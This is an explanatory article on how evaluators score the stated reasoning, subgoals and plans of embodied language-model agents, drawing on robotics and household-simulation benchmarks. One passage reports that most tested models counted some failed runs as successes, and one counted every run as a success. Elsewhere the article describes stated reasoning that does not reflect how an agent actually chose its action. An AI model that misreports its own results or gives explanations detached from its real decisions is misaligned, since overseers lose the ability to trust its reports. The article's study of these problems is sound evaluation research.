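# Evaluating the stated reasoning and subgoals of embodied language-model agents

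## What embodied agents write down and what evaluators want to learn from it

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts through a real or simulated body, so that each action changes what it perceives next. Household robots, self-driving cars and characters in simulated kitchens are examples. Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models to control many such agents. Before acting, the model can write down what the camera shows, why one move looks better than another, and which step of the task it is working on. Developers read this text when they debug a robot. Evaluators also score it to find out why an agent fails and whether it understands its task.

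A sentence that helps with one of those aims can be useless for the other. A robot may state a correct plan and then drop the cup, or it may do the right thing for a reason it never wrote down.

### The loop, and where the text comes in

The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a task loop. At each step the agent has a goal and a record of what has happened so far. It picks an action, the action changes the surroundings, and a new observation joins the record. For a robot, the observation is usually a camera image, perhaps with joint positions or touch-sensor readings. The loop runs until the agent stops or reaches its limit on time or steps.

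Embodied agents write text between observing and acting. In *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test suite of 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments, the model follows a fixed routine at every planning step. It describes the current image, reflects on its past actions and the feedback on them, reasons about how to reach the goal, writes a plan in words and converts that plan into commands. It returns all this as structured output, with named fields that a program can read separately. If a command fails, the model plans again from the latest state.

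Only the commands move anything directly. The description, the reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its action to explain or work out what to do) and the plan in words can affect the world only by influencing what the model writes after them. Whether they do is an important open question in each case.

### Picking a skill and producing a movement

Some agents choose actions from a list. In one of the household environments of Yang and colleagues, the list has between 171 and 298 entries, such as "find an apple", and the simulator carries out the smaller movements that each entry stands for. Finding a towel, for example, may mean turning, scanning the room and walking over. At the lowest level, a command to a robot arm is typically seven numbers, three for the change in position, three for the rotation and one to open or close the gripper.

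A vision-language-action model, or VLA, works at that lower level. It turns images and an instruction directly into robot or vehicle movements, sometimes with text in between. Many current robots combine the two kinds of model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) pairs an orchestrator with a VLA. The orchestrator breaks a task into steps and decides when each step is over, and the VLA receives the steps in ordinary language and moves the arms. The VLA can also write text. While a humanoid packed a bag, its VLA wrote a "next step" (pick up the tennis ball with the left hand) and a "motion description" (left arm moves forward). When a water bottle slipped from the right hand and landed near the left one, the next line of text changed to picking it up with the left hand.

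The July 2026 version keeps this division of labour, with one model reasoning about the steps and tracking progress and another converting vision and language into motor control (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google DeepMind introduced its newest VLA in November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable.

If an agent's text names a cup and its chosen skill is "pick up the cup", a program can compare the two. If the action is a stream of seven-number commands, someone first has to work out whether the arm's path amounts to picking up a cup. Some VLAs write no reasoning to compare with their actions. In *Latent Reasoning VLA*, Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on written reasoning and then gradually replaced the words with internal numerical states. They did this for speed, because VLAs that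 write out their reasoning may issue fewer than five commands a second. The replacement cut the delay by up to 90%, but it also removed the text that an evaluator would have scored.

### A key, a door and a ball

The following example is invented. A wall divides a small grid into a west room and an east room, and the only door in the wall is locked. The agent must fetch a ball from the east room. It stands in the west room, facing the door, and the key lies three squares to its south. It can move forward, turn left or right, pick things up and open doors. Its first output has four fields:

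| Field | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Observation | Locked door ahead, to the east. Key three squares to the south. No ball in view. |
| Reasoning | The ball must be behind the door. I have no key, so I need to get the key before I can open it. |
| Subgoal | Pick up the key. |
| Next action | Turn right. |

An agent that faces east and turns right will face south, towards the key, so all of this looks fine. That judgment involves four separate questions, and for each one we could change the example so that its answer is no while the other answers could still be yes.

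Evaluators may ask whether an agent's stated subgoals, the intermediate conditions or steps it says it is pursuing on the way to its goal, are valid. A set of subgoals is valid if the agent could carry them out and would reach the goal by doing so. Getting the key, opening the door and taking the ball would be valid here. Suppose there is also a second key that does not fit the lock, and the agent mistakes it for the right one and heads towards it. The plan is invalid because the agent misread the picture, and following it would leave the agent unable to open the door. Yet the agent's movement matches its subgoal, its reasoning may well have produced that movement, and it may know what keys are for.

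Does the action match the subgoal? This is reasoning-action consistency. Keep the original grid and the original text, but let the last field read "turn left", so that the agent ends up facing north with its back to the key. Suppose the cause is that the agent mixes up left and right. Then its reasoning does govern its action, since it would have turned right had the text put the key to the north. So an action can depend on the text and still contradict it. (Some papers call consistency "faithfulness", which makes this case very hard to describe.)

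Stated reasoning is faithful, as the term is used here, if it reflects the process that actually produced the action. All four fields in the table could stay exactly the same even if the reasoning were unfaithful. Suppose that in every grid the model met in training, the key lay to the right of the starting square, and the model learned to open with a right turn. Such a cue is a shortcut because it lets a model choose an action without using its stated reasoning. If the reasoning were deleted, or rewritten so that the key lay to the north, the agent would still turn right. In the original output, the subgoal is still valid, the action still matches it, and the model may even understand locks, but an evaluator can't detect the shortcut from that output alone.

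A subgoal can be correct without showing understanding, because the model may be repeating a stock phrase. For example, a model might write "pick up the key" whenever the picture contains a door, because every training text with a door in it had that line. In this grid the subgoal is valid, the right turn matches it, and the turn does follow from the text. But the model would still write "pick up the key" if the door were unlocked or the agent already had the key in its hand.

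An evaluator who knows the rules of the grid can determine validity and consistency from a single output, and a program can do much of this by turning the subgoals into actions and running them. The evaluator cannot assess faithfulness or understanding this way, because the shortcut model and the stock-phrase model produce word for word the same output as an agent with neither fault. To tell them apart, someone has to change the text or the grid and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

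### Why a success rate cannot locate a failure

If the evaluator of these four agents records only whether each one fetched the ball, the agent with the wrong key scores zero. The agent that confuses left and right probably does too, for an unrelated reason. The shortcut model and the stock-phrase model both get full marks. A developer who sees only the 50% average can't tell whether to fix the vision, the steering or the training data.

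Real evaluations run into the same thing. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedLab*, built a simulated laboratory in which agents write code to operate a robot arm and carry out 35 science experiments. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of them. To see what held agents back, they picked five of the experiments and took over parts of the job:

| Help given on the five experiments | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
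|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| The method and its formulas | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Every physical operation carried out | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Both | 80% | 70% | 40% |

GPT-6 Astra mostly knew how to measure a focal length or titrate an acid, though the 20% alone might suggest otherwise. It could not handle the apparatus, and telling it the method did not help. The odd result in the bottom row may be partly noise, since it covers five experiments, but Gao and colleagues saw agents follow the supplied steps without adapting to what was happening on the bench, for instance reading a pointer before the tray had come to rest.

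Sorting failures by cause takes less work and gives the same information. The Gemini Robotics Team did this for long tasks on real robots, comparing two orchestrators that instructed the same VLA. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as the orchestrator, 25.5% of subtasks failed because the plan or instruction was wrong, 6% because the agent ended the step too early or too late, and 13% because the VLA did not manage the movement. With a specialised orchestrator, the figures were 9%, 4% and 9%. Most of the gain came from better planning, but movement failures also fell, even though the VLA had not changed. This may be chance, or poor instructions may make movements harder, in which case some of the 13% were planning failures counted as movement failures.

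One remedy is to attribute each failure to its earliest cause, as *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) does. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, models that chose actions directly failed on 39.8% of tasks because a proposed action could not have its intended effect, for example because the object was out of reach. On another 48.8%, no such action stopped them, but they missed the goal because they repeated the same steps, used up their budget or declared the task done too soon.

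Evaluators cannot rely on an agent's own account of whether it succeeded. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared the simulator's record of each finished task with the model's own assessment of the outcome. Claude had no failures. Every other model counted some failed runs as successes, and DeepSeek V3.1 counted every run as a success.

Of the 64 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only five directly assess whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions, and three directly assess whether it can verify an outcome. The rest measure these abilities through task success, if at all.

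### Two systems from 2022

The idea of scoring the plan apart from its execution is not new. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, presented SayCan, a system for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. A language model estimates, for every skill on a fixed list, how likely that skill is to be a proper next step for the user's instruction. A separate learned function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from where the robot now stands. The system multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product:

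$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction, $s$ the current state, $\ell_\pi$ the verbal label of skill $\pi$, and $c_\pi$ the event that the skill succeeds. The system then adds the selected label to the prompt and repeats the procedure until it selects "done".

Three human raters judged whether the chosen skills could achieve the instruction (plan success) and whether the robot actually achieved it (execution success), with two votes out of three deciding. Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the system scored 84% on plans and 74% on execution. In the real kitchen it scored 81% and 60%, so plan success fell by 3 percentage points and execution success by 14. The gap between planning and execution was wider for 21 requests involving drawers, where every plan was right but the robot carried out only a third of the requests.

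SayCan's basic version wrote little besides the names of its skills, so the step it stated and the step it attempted were the same. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) separated the two by letting a language model write "thoughts" between its actions. A thought doesn't change the environment and only adds to the text the model reads before its next action. In a text version of ALFWorld, the model solved 71% of the games with the best prompt that included thoughts and 45% with the best prompt that didn't. Yao and colleagues also found early evidence that correct answers can come with invented reasoning or facts. They read a sample of correct answers to factual questions and found this problem in 6% of those from ReAct and 14% of those from a model that reasoned without looking anything up.

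*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether the thoughts were responsible for the 71% and found evidence against this. Performance depended on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on interleaving thoughts with actions or on the particular content of the thoughts. Even replacing words with synonyms was enough to disrupt the method.

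## How the written reasoning and subgoals are produced

A general-purpose language model writes down a subgoal because it is prompted to. A VLA usually can't do this on request and has to learn from robot recordings to which an annotator has added written reasoning. The annotator often writes this reasoning after the robot has taken the action it explains.

### Asking for a plan

The prompt usually contains a schema, a template that names each field and describes what belongs in it. *Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) compared three schemas on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has 50 moves to reach a square with a reward. The "action only" schema has one field, for the next move. The "simple plan" schema adds a plan field before it, where the model should think about what to do next. In the "focused plan" schema, the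 model first uses its memory to choose a position to head for, then analyses which move gets it there, then gives the move.

When the prompt gave the reward's location, the schema hardly mattered, and the GPT and Gemini models succeeded in 95 to 100% of episodes. In a harder version the reward lies on a random square and the agent has to search for it. These are the success rates over 100 episodes:

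| Model | Action only | Simple plan | Focused plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 49% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 84% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 68% | 27% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 68% | 86% | 86% |

A simple plan field raised GPT-4's score by 14 points and Gemini 1.5's by 18, but lowered Gemini 1.0's by 41, the largest effect in the table. The more detailed planning instructions did no better than the simple ones for the two stronger models. All four models are old (this GPT-4 dates from June 2023), so the table is a poor guide to how a plan field affects current models.

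The hundred episodes are also weaker evidence than they look. The models ran at temperature zero, where a model nearly always picks its likeliest next word, and the agent gets no clue to where the reward is until it steps on it. An agent should therefore walk almost the same route every time, and its success rate is roughly the share of the 25 squares that the route covers. GPT-4's 14 points may come from a route that covers just three or four more squares.

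*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the same researchers, gives identical figures for these models, so it is not a replication. Its conclusion that the plan prompts improve performance does not account for the Gemini 1.0 results. It also reports a test on Atari games, in which GPT-4o worked out that it should fetch the key in *Montezuma's Revenge* but still scored zero.

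Sasso and colleagues add every plan to the agent's memory, so a planning agent rereads all its earlier plans before each move, while the action-only agent rereads only its past moves and their results. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the gain comes from writing a new plan or from rereading old ones.

### Why the order of the fields matters

Most language models write from left to right. They choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends only on the prompt and the tokens already there. Let $o$ be the prompt with the current observation, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the action. If the reasoning field comes first, the model draws

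$$r \sim p(r \mid o), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid o, r).$$

If the action field comes first, it draws

$$a \sim p(a \mid o), \qquad r \sim p(r \mid o, a).$$

In the second case $r$ is missing from the expression for $a$. Suppose the agent at the locked door had to fill in "next action" before "reasoning". Its sentence about needing the key could then play no part in the decision to turn right. (The request for reasons sits in the prompt and might still change the move, but the reasons themselves can't.)

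*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy language models lose on maths problems when they have to state the answer before the working. Qwen2.5-7B, which generates text from left to right, lost up to 67% of its accuracy. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, lost at most 14%. Unlike left-to-right models, diffusion models start with every position blank, predict all the positions together and fix their most confident predictions first. On the hardest problems, LLaDA fixed the answer at around step 203 of 256, even though the answer appeared above the working. An evaluator therefore can't use the order of such a model's fields to infer the order of its reasoning.

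Some interfaces prevent a model from writing out its reasoning before it answers. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard maths problems when it could reason freely first. It solved 51% when the answer had to be valid JSON, a common format for named fields, but that drop is small enough to be due to chance. It solved 10% when the interface forced it to reply with only a function call. A developer whose agent acts through function calls may be limiting it in this way without noticing. The size of the effect depends on the task, since GPT-4 crossed the small grid every time without writing a plan when the prompt included the reward's location.

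Putting the reasoning first allows the text to influence the action but doesn't guarantee that it will. The shortcut model in the key-and-door example wrote its reasons first but would have turned right whatever they were. Many current models also reason at length before they fill in any fields. Such a model may have picked its action before it reaches the "reasoning" field, and what it writes there may be a summary of its earlier reasoning.

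### When old plans return as input

The rule about order holds only within a single step. If the agent's program copies each output into the next prompt, a justification the model wrote after move five becomes part of the input for move six.

In the grid study, the prompt for the twentieth move contains nineteen earlier plans. A good plan can therefore keep the agent on course, but an error, such as the claim that the east side holds nothing, can mislead the model at every later move. A subgoal that stays the same for ten steps is also hard to interpret, since the model may have worked it out again at each step or worked it out once and then copied it.

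In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often an agent wrote a new plan, keeping only the latest one in the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B played Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. Its average reward was 0.343 with no plans, 0.379 with a new plan every four steps and 0.349 with a new plan at every step. Planning at every step produced almost 70 times as much text as not planning, but barely raised the reward. In a second environment, where the agent searches a partly hidden network for a target, the agent that planned at every step backtracked more than any other, which Paglieri and colleagues think happened because it kept changing its plan.

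An agent that plans every four steps takes three of every four actions under a subgoal it wrote for an earlier situation. If a zombie appears before the next planning step and the agent runs away, its action contradicts the last subgoal it wrote, and the evaluator has to decide whether to penalize the inconsistency.

### Reasons for someone else's movements

Robot recordings hold camera images and arm positions, and no reasons. To train a VLA that writes reasons, developers have to add them afterwards, and they often give the job to another model. Shou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, published the prompts they used for this, so it is possible to follow each stage:

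1. A rule-based program labels what each arm does in every frame. A closing gripper becomes "grasp", an opening one "release", a travelling arm "move" with a direction, and anything else "idle".
2. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, receives the goal of the task and this list of arm actions, and writes a narrative of two to four sentences in chronological order.
3. From the narrative it extracts a list of subtasks, typically two to five, such as "Pick up red cup".
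4. It receives the subtasks and the arm actions once more, matches each subtask to a stretch of frames and writes up to 50 words of reasoning for it.

In the prompt for the last stage, Shou and colleagues tell Qwen3-VL that it is the "autonomous onboard controller of a robot" in the middle of a task, and ask for its "internal decision-making logic" in the first person. In fact, the movement is over, something else was controlling the arms, and Qwen3-VL has the full list of what they did. The prompt also forbids it to claim that a subtask has started while the logs show an idle arm. So the reasoning agrees with the action because Qwen3-VL was instructed to make it agree.

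HALO learns from these texts in the reverse order. At run time it has the instruction $l$ and the recent camera images $o$. It writes the reasoning $r$, then generates a picture $\hat{o}$ of how the scene should look when the subtask is done, and only then produces the movement $a$:

$$r \sim P(\cdot \mid l, o), \qquad \hat{o} \sim P(\cdot \mid l, o, r), \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid l, o, r, \hat{o}).$$

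In the training data the dependence ran the other way. With $Q$ for the annotator and $1{:}T$ for the whole recording, the text came from

$$r \sim Q(\cdot \mid l, o_{1:T}, a_{1:T}).$$

Suppose HALO writes "I see the cup on my left, so I will reach with my left arm". It has learned to write sentences like those Qwen3-VL wrote about similar scenes, and the "I" comes from a line in a prompt. The sentence may still describe the scene correctly and state the right next step, and a developer can use it for both purposes. But it deserves little trust as a report of how HALO chose its movement, because nothing in the training compared the text with how HALO chooses. The training objective adds the errors in text, picture and movement, each measured against the dataset. A model could do well on all three by reproducing the annotator's prose while choosing its movements directly from the camera images,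 without using the text.

### Annotators who know what happens next

An annotator who has seen a whole driving recording can cite a cause that had not yet occurred when the car acted, such as a pedestrian who steps out two seconds after the car brakes. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving VLA, calls this "causal confusion" and accepts only causes observable before the decision. Other projects supply some information about the future but limit its use. The annotation prompt in *UniUGP* (2025) includes the car's future positions, with an instruction not to base the reasoning on them. For *nuReasoning* (2026), annotators must pick out the critical objects from past and present observations alone, but the path the car actually took overrides any other input that conflicts with it.

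Knowing the outcome seems to make the explanations worse. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), human raters scored explanations lower on "causal faithfulness" when the writer had seen the true future path, and severe hallucinations were much more common in those explanations. The raters judged whether an explanation identifies real evidence in the scene that supports the action, not whether it describes the driver's actual reasoning. But if annotators who know the outcome describe even the scene less well, HALO's labels may have the same problem, although a table with a few cups is easier to describe correctly than a road junction.

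One solution is to collect language that precedes the action. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) uses instructions that people spoke during the drive and compares them with labels written afterwards for the same videos. The spoken instructions came before the actions, but an instruction such as "turn left here" does not give a reason for turning, and the paper acknowledges that its tests do not establish what caused the human driver's action.

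### Whether the model comes to use the text

HALO may still use the text it writes. A model trained to predict movements from inputs that include a text will learn to use the text if it helps, regardless of who wrote it or when. Writing the text in hindsight may even encourage this, since an annotator who already knows the movement can include information about it. If HALO's movement does depend on its text, then the text is part of the process that produced the movement and is faithful to that extent, however the training examples were made.

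Shou and colleagues tested versions of HALO with parts removed, on 50 simulated tasks:

| Generated before the movement | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Text and subgoal picture | 80.5% | 26.4% |
| Subgoal picture only | 77.8% | 18.3% |
| Text only | 76.1% | 22.5% |
| Neither | 75.3% | 21.2% |

On its own, the text adds about one point. Together with the picture, it adds 2.7 points in clean scenes and 8.1 in randomised ones, perhaps because it helps HALO generate the right picture. But the version without text or picture was also never trained on the annotated reasoning, so part of the benefit might come from learning to write the text rather than from writing it.

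Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, separated the effect of training on reasoning from the effect of writing it out at test time. They trained a VLA on annotated reasoning but left the reasoning out of some examples, so that they could switch the writing on or off in the same model. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, the model succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing its reasoning, against 90.8% for a model that always wrote its reasoning first. Training on the reasoning had helped, but writing it out added little. Replacing the reasoning with empty tokens made performance worse, which counts against the idea that reasoning helps only by giving the model more computation.

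Generating the written reasoning did help on real-robot tasks from the more varied Bridge dataset. Without it, the robot more often went for the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the reasoning in LIBERO varies so little within a task that the model can memorise it. If they are right, the same training method can produce text that affects the model's actions in one setting but not in another. Careful labels don't guarantee that the text will affect actions either. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that the stated reasoning of Alpamayo-1.5, a later model in the Alpamayo family, had no measurable influence on its driving.

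Training also affects whether an agent acts on a plan. Paglieri and colleagues had a small model imitate 1,024 Crafter games played by a larger one, which wrote plans before acting. The small model earned a reward of 0.343 when it imitated both plans and actions, and 0.286 when it imitated only the actions. But it did not reliably follow human-written plans until it was also trained by reinforcement learning, in which it played the game itself and learned from its score. Under human direction it then collected a diamond, which it had never done alone. A likely reason is that a model can imitate plans and actions well without connecting them, whereas a plan improves the score only if the agent acts on it. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized the agent for every token of plan, however, it wrote fewer and shorter plans and scored about as well as before. An agent can evidently follow a plan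 it is given and still have little need for the plans it writes itself.

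## Scoring subgoals by turning them into actions

Anyone who knows the rules of an environment can check a plan by carrying it out. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) automates this check for household tasks. A language model writes a list of subgoals, a search program looks for actions that would achieve them, and a simulator runs the actions to test whether they complete the task.

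The model receives the list of objects, their initial states and the goal only as text, so the benchmark leaves out errors of perception. Writing subgoals is one of four tests. In the others, the model translates an instruction into formal goal conditions, writes the actions itself, or states what each action requires and changes. For each test, the benchmark supplies correct data for the rest of the task.

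The tasks come from two simulators. VirtualHome has 338 instructions for activities such as washing clothes or browsing the internet, which take about nine actions on average. BEHAVIOR has 100 tasks, which take almost fifteen actions on average and have stricter rules about what each action requires.

### Conditions joined by "then"

A subgoal in this benchmark is usually a condition on the world. For the action "pick up the rag", the matching subgoal is `holding(agent, rag)`. The model can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", or with quantifiers such as "every" and "exactly two". It orders them with "then".

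This notation is a small part of linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what is true at different points in a sequence. A condition without "then" counts as satisfied if it is true at some moment. The formula "$\phi_1$ then $\phi_2$" counts as satisfied if we can cut the sequence in two so that $\phi_1$ comes true before the cut and $\phi_2$ after it:

$$\mathrm{eval}(\phi_1 \text{ then } \phi_2,\ \bar t) = \exists k.\ \phi_1(\bar t_{\le k}) \wedge \phi_2(\bar t_{>k})$$

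Here $\bar t$ is the sequence of states and actions, and $k$ is the step at which we cut it.

The definition doesn't require $\phi_1$ to stay true. In one BEHAVIOR task, a model first put plywood sheet 78 next to sheet 79 and then put sheet 79 next to sheet 80. Moving sheet 79 undid the first step, so the task failed even though each subgoal had come true. The notation also has no "always" or "until", so a model can't write "keep the cup upright until it is on the table".

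### From conditions to a score

The evaluation runs as follows:

1. A parser checks the grammar of the subgoals and looks up every object and predicate in the environment's vocabulary.
2. A breadth-first search starts from the initial state. It tries every single action, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it reaches a state where the first subgoal is true.
3. The search starts again from that state and looks for the second subgoal, then the third, and joins the pieces into one sequence of actions.
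4. The simulator runs the sequence. Execution success means that every action was possible, and task success means that the sequence also achieved the goal.
5. Several action sequences may satisfy the same subgoals. The benchmark limits the number of actions per subgoal to keep this set finite, scores every sequence in it and reports the best score.

If $\bar a_1, \dots, \bar a_n$ are the sequences found for the subgoals $\bar\phi$, and $m$ is either of the two measures, then

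$$\mathrm{score}(\bar\phi) = \max_{i}\ m(\bar a_i).$$

The action test uses the same two measures, but the model writes one sequence itself, so it gets no help from a search and there is no maximum to take over several sequences.

### The key and the door again

Consider the locked door from the earlier example. Suppose the agent stands on the square next to the door, can pick up or open whatever is on the square it faces, and can carry several things. The key is three squares to the south and the ball is two squares beyond the door. A sensible plan is:

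`holding(key) then open(door) then holding(ball)`

The search needs four actions to get the key (turn right, forward, forward, pick up), six to turn round, walk back, face the door and open it, and three to reach the ball and pick it up. The simulator runs all thirteen, the agent ends up with the ball, and the plan gets full marks. The search chooses the turns, so an agent that mixes up left and right would also get full marks for this plan, which is reasonable in a test of subgoals alone.

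But the search can also do planning that the model left out. Without a limit on the search's length, the single subgoal `holding(ball)` would also get full marks, even though it only repeats the goal from the prompt, because the search would find all thirteen actions, including the trip to the key. A plan to open the door, then get the key, then get the ball would pass too. The search would include getting the key to open the door, so the next subgoal would already be met.

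If the search is limited to eight actions per subgoal, the sensible plan still passes, because its longest subgoal takes six. The other two fail, because one needs thirteen actions for a single subgoal and the other needs ten to open the door. So the limit largely determines how much planning the model has to do. The score itself doesn't show how much the search added.

The best-of rule also favours the model when its subgoal is vague. If there is a second key that doesn't fit, and the model writes "hold some key, then open the door", some of the resulting sequences use the right key and others the wrong one. The benchmark keeps the best sequence, so the model passes, though it could have failed if it had named the wrong key. A real robot would have to pick one of the keys, and the subgoal doesn't specify which.

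### What counts as an error

When something is wrong with a plan, the benchmark gives the error a type. These are the main ones, with examples from the grid:

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The plan names an object, predicate or action outside the vocabulary | Hold the crowbar |
| Affordance | The object does not allow the action | Open the wall |
| Additional step | The intended effect is already true | Open a door that is open |
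| Missing step | A requirement is false and has never been true | Open the door without ever having held the key |
| Wrong order | A requirement is false now but was true earlier | Get the key, put it down, then open the door |

There are also parsing errors and predicates with the wrong number of arguments, both rare in the larger models.

The last two definitions can mislead, because the missing-step rates include some plans that have the right steps in the wrong order. If an agent tries the locked door first and plans to get the key afterwards, the benchmark records a missing step, because the agent had not held the key by the time it failed.

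These are the rates for subgoal plans by GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering:

| Error | GPT-4o, VirtualHome | GPT-4o, BEHAVIOR | o1-preview, VirtualHome | o1-preview, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 6.2% | 3% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Affordance | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 3% |
| Additional step | 15.7% | 5% | 12.1% | 7% |
| Missing step | 2.4% | 36% | 2.7% | 25% |
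| Wrong order | 1.2% | 6% | 0.3% | 5% |

Across the 18 models that Li and colleagues tested, 10 to 34% of plans in VirtualHome had additional steps, and 25 to 59% of plans in BEHAVIOR were missing steps.

Additional steps are the most common error in VirtualHome, but they don't by themselves lower the score. There, 90.2% of GPT-4o's plans ran to the end, and hallucinations, missing steps and wrong order account for the other 9.8%. The plans with additional steps must therefore be among those that ran.

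It may not be much of an error either. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) prints a full prompt for the subgoal test. In one of its worked examples, the goal is a DVD player that is closed, plugged in and switched on. The player starts closed and plugged in, yet the example's answer lists both conditions as a subgoal. A model that imitates this example will produce extra steps.

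Missing steps are more serious. One BEHAVIOR plan had the agent put an onion on a countertop while the onion was still inside a closed container. Models kept making this mistake even when the prompt included a warning about closed containers.

### Why the order reverses

The 2024 results are history by now, but they show how much the scoring method matters. These are the task success rates of five of the models:

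| Model | VirtualHome, subgoals | VirtualHome, actions | BEHAVIOR, subgoals | BEHAVIOR, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.4% | 65.2% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 71.5% | 49% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.1% | 76.1% | 39% | 60% |
| o1-mini | 79.3% | 71.5% | 31% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8% | 21.3% | 22% | 10% |

(For o1-preview's subgoals in BEHAVIOR, the more detailed tables in the paper give 57%.)

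All 18 models did better on subgoals than on actions in VirtualHome, but 13 of them did better on actions in BEHAVIOR. GPT-4o was not one of the 13, so comparing its VirtualHome scores with o1-preview's BEHAVIOR scores mixes the difference between models with the difference between environments. But o1-preview's own scores also show the reversal. It scored 24 points higher on subgoals in VirtualHome and 21 points higher on actions in BEHAVIOR.

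Li and colleagues give good reasons why BEHAVIOR is harder. Its tasks are longer, and many of its goals apply to every object of some kind, so forgetting one object fails the whole goal. It also checks more requirements, such as holding a cleaning tool to wash something, which VirtualHome doesn't require. But these differences make both tests harder, so they don't explain why subgoals are affected more.

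In VirtualHome, GPT-4o left out a necessary step in 15.1% of its action sequences but in only 2.4% of its subgoal plans. That difference of about 13 points makes up most of the 16-point gap between its two scores. The search is the likely cause, because it can fill in steps such as standing up or walking to the sink, which a model has to include itself when it writes actions instead of conditions.

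In BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o left out steps in 36% of its plans on both tests, so the search apparently gave it no advantage. An unlimited search would have added the missing step of opening the onion's container. The limit on actions per subgoal probably prevented this, since longer tasks leave longer gaps to fill. The paper's main text describes this limit, but its appendix says there was no need to control the size of the search.

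The explanation is different for o1-preview in VirtualHome. Of its action sequences, 6.6% failed to parse and 11.5% contained hallucinations, compared with 0% and 1.5% of its subgoals. These errors of form could therefore account for about 17 points of its 24-point gap. Li and colleagues also suspect that some models "overthink" these short tasks and act on irrelevant objects.

In BEHAVIOR, o1-preview left out a necessary step in 6% of its action sequences and in 25% of its subgoal plans. It could evidently produce many of these steps when it had to write every action. When asked only for conditions, it left out some steps that the search then failed to supply. This may partly be because the action test, as Li and colleagues define it, gives the model the rules of the environment and the subgoal test does not (though they also say that their action prompts contain little detail). Or the request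 for subgoals may invite a coarser answer, as a person asked for the main stages of cleaning a fridge might leave out opening its door. Either way, o1-preview's 60% is weak evidence that it lacks knowledge of the missing steps.

### Mistaking a step for the goal

The subgoal test gives the model the correct final goal. In the goal interpretation test, the model must infer the goal from an instruction, and it often includes intermediate steps in its answer. For the task "Drink" in VirtualHome, GPT-4o listed an open freezer and water inside a glass among the conditions that should hold at the end. An agent that followed this list literally would have to leave the freezer open.

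Li and colleagues suggest that the model puts its intermediate reasoning in the answer because the prompt asks only for the final conditions and leaves no room for explanation. If so, the mistake resembles the effect of the restrictive interfaces described earlier, and a field for reasoning might reduce it. The output alone doesn't show that GPT-4o thinks drinking requires the freezer to be open at the end.

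In VirtualHome, only 26% of the final conditions GPT-4o listed were in the reference answer, compared with 77% in BEHAVIOR. Intermediate steps are one of several causes of the mismatches, and another is that everyday language leaves out physical detail. When asked to serve a meal, every model put the chicken on the table, but the reference answer has the chicken on a plate and the plate on the table.

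These mistakes carry over into the plan. When GPT-4o wrote subgoals in BEHAVIOR for a goal it had interpreted itself, its success rate fell from 48% to 38%. The usual subgoal score therefore overestimates how well the same model would plan from an ordinary instruction.

### Learning what the evaluator wants

In 2025 the benchmark became a competition with 58 teams and a hidden set of new tasks. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge*, compared the winners with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special preparation:

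| System | VirtualHome, subgoals | VirtualHome, actions | BEHAVIOR, subgoals | BEHAVIOR, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 67.6% | 59% | 72% |
| AxisTilted2 (first place) | 78.7% | 82.6% | 97% | 98% |
| SingaX (second place) | 79.3% | 81.9% | 79% | 85% |
| CtrlAct (third place) | 73.3% | 71.6% | 96% | 85% |

These numbers can't be compared directly with those of 2024 because the tasks had changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro still shows the familiar pattern, scoring higher on subgoals in VirtualHome and on actions in BEHAVIOR. The pattern did not hold for systems prepared for the benchmark. In BEHAVIOR, the winning team scored almost the same on subgoals and actions, and CtrlAct scored higher on subgoals.

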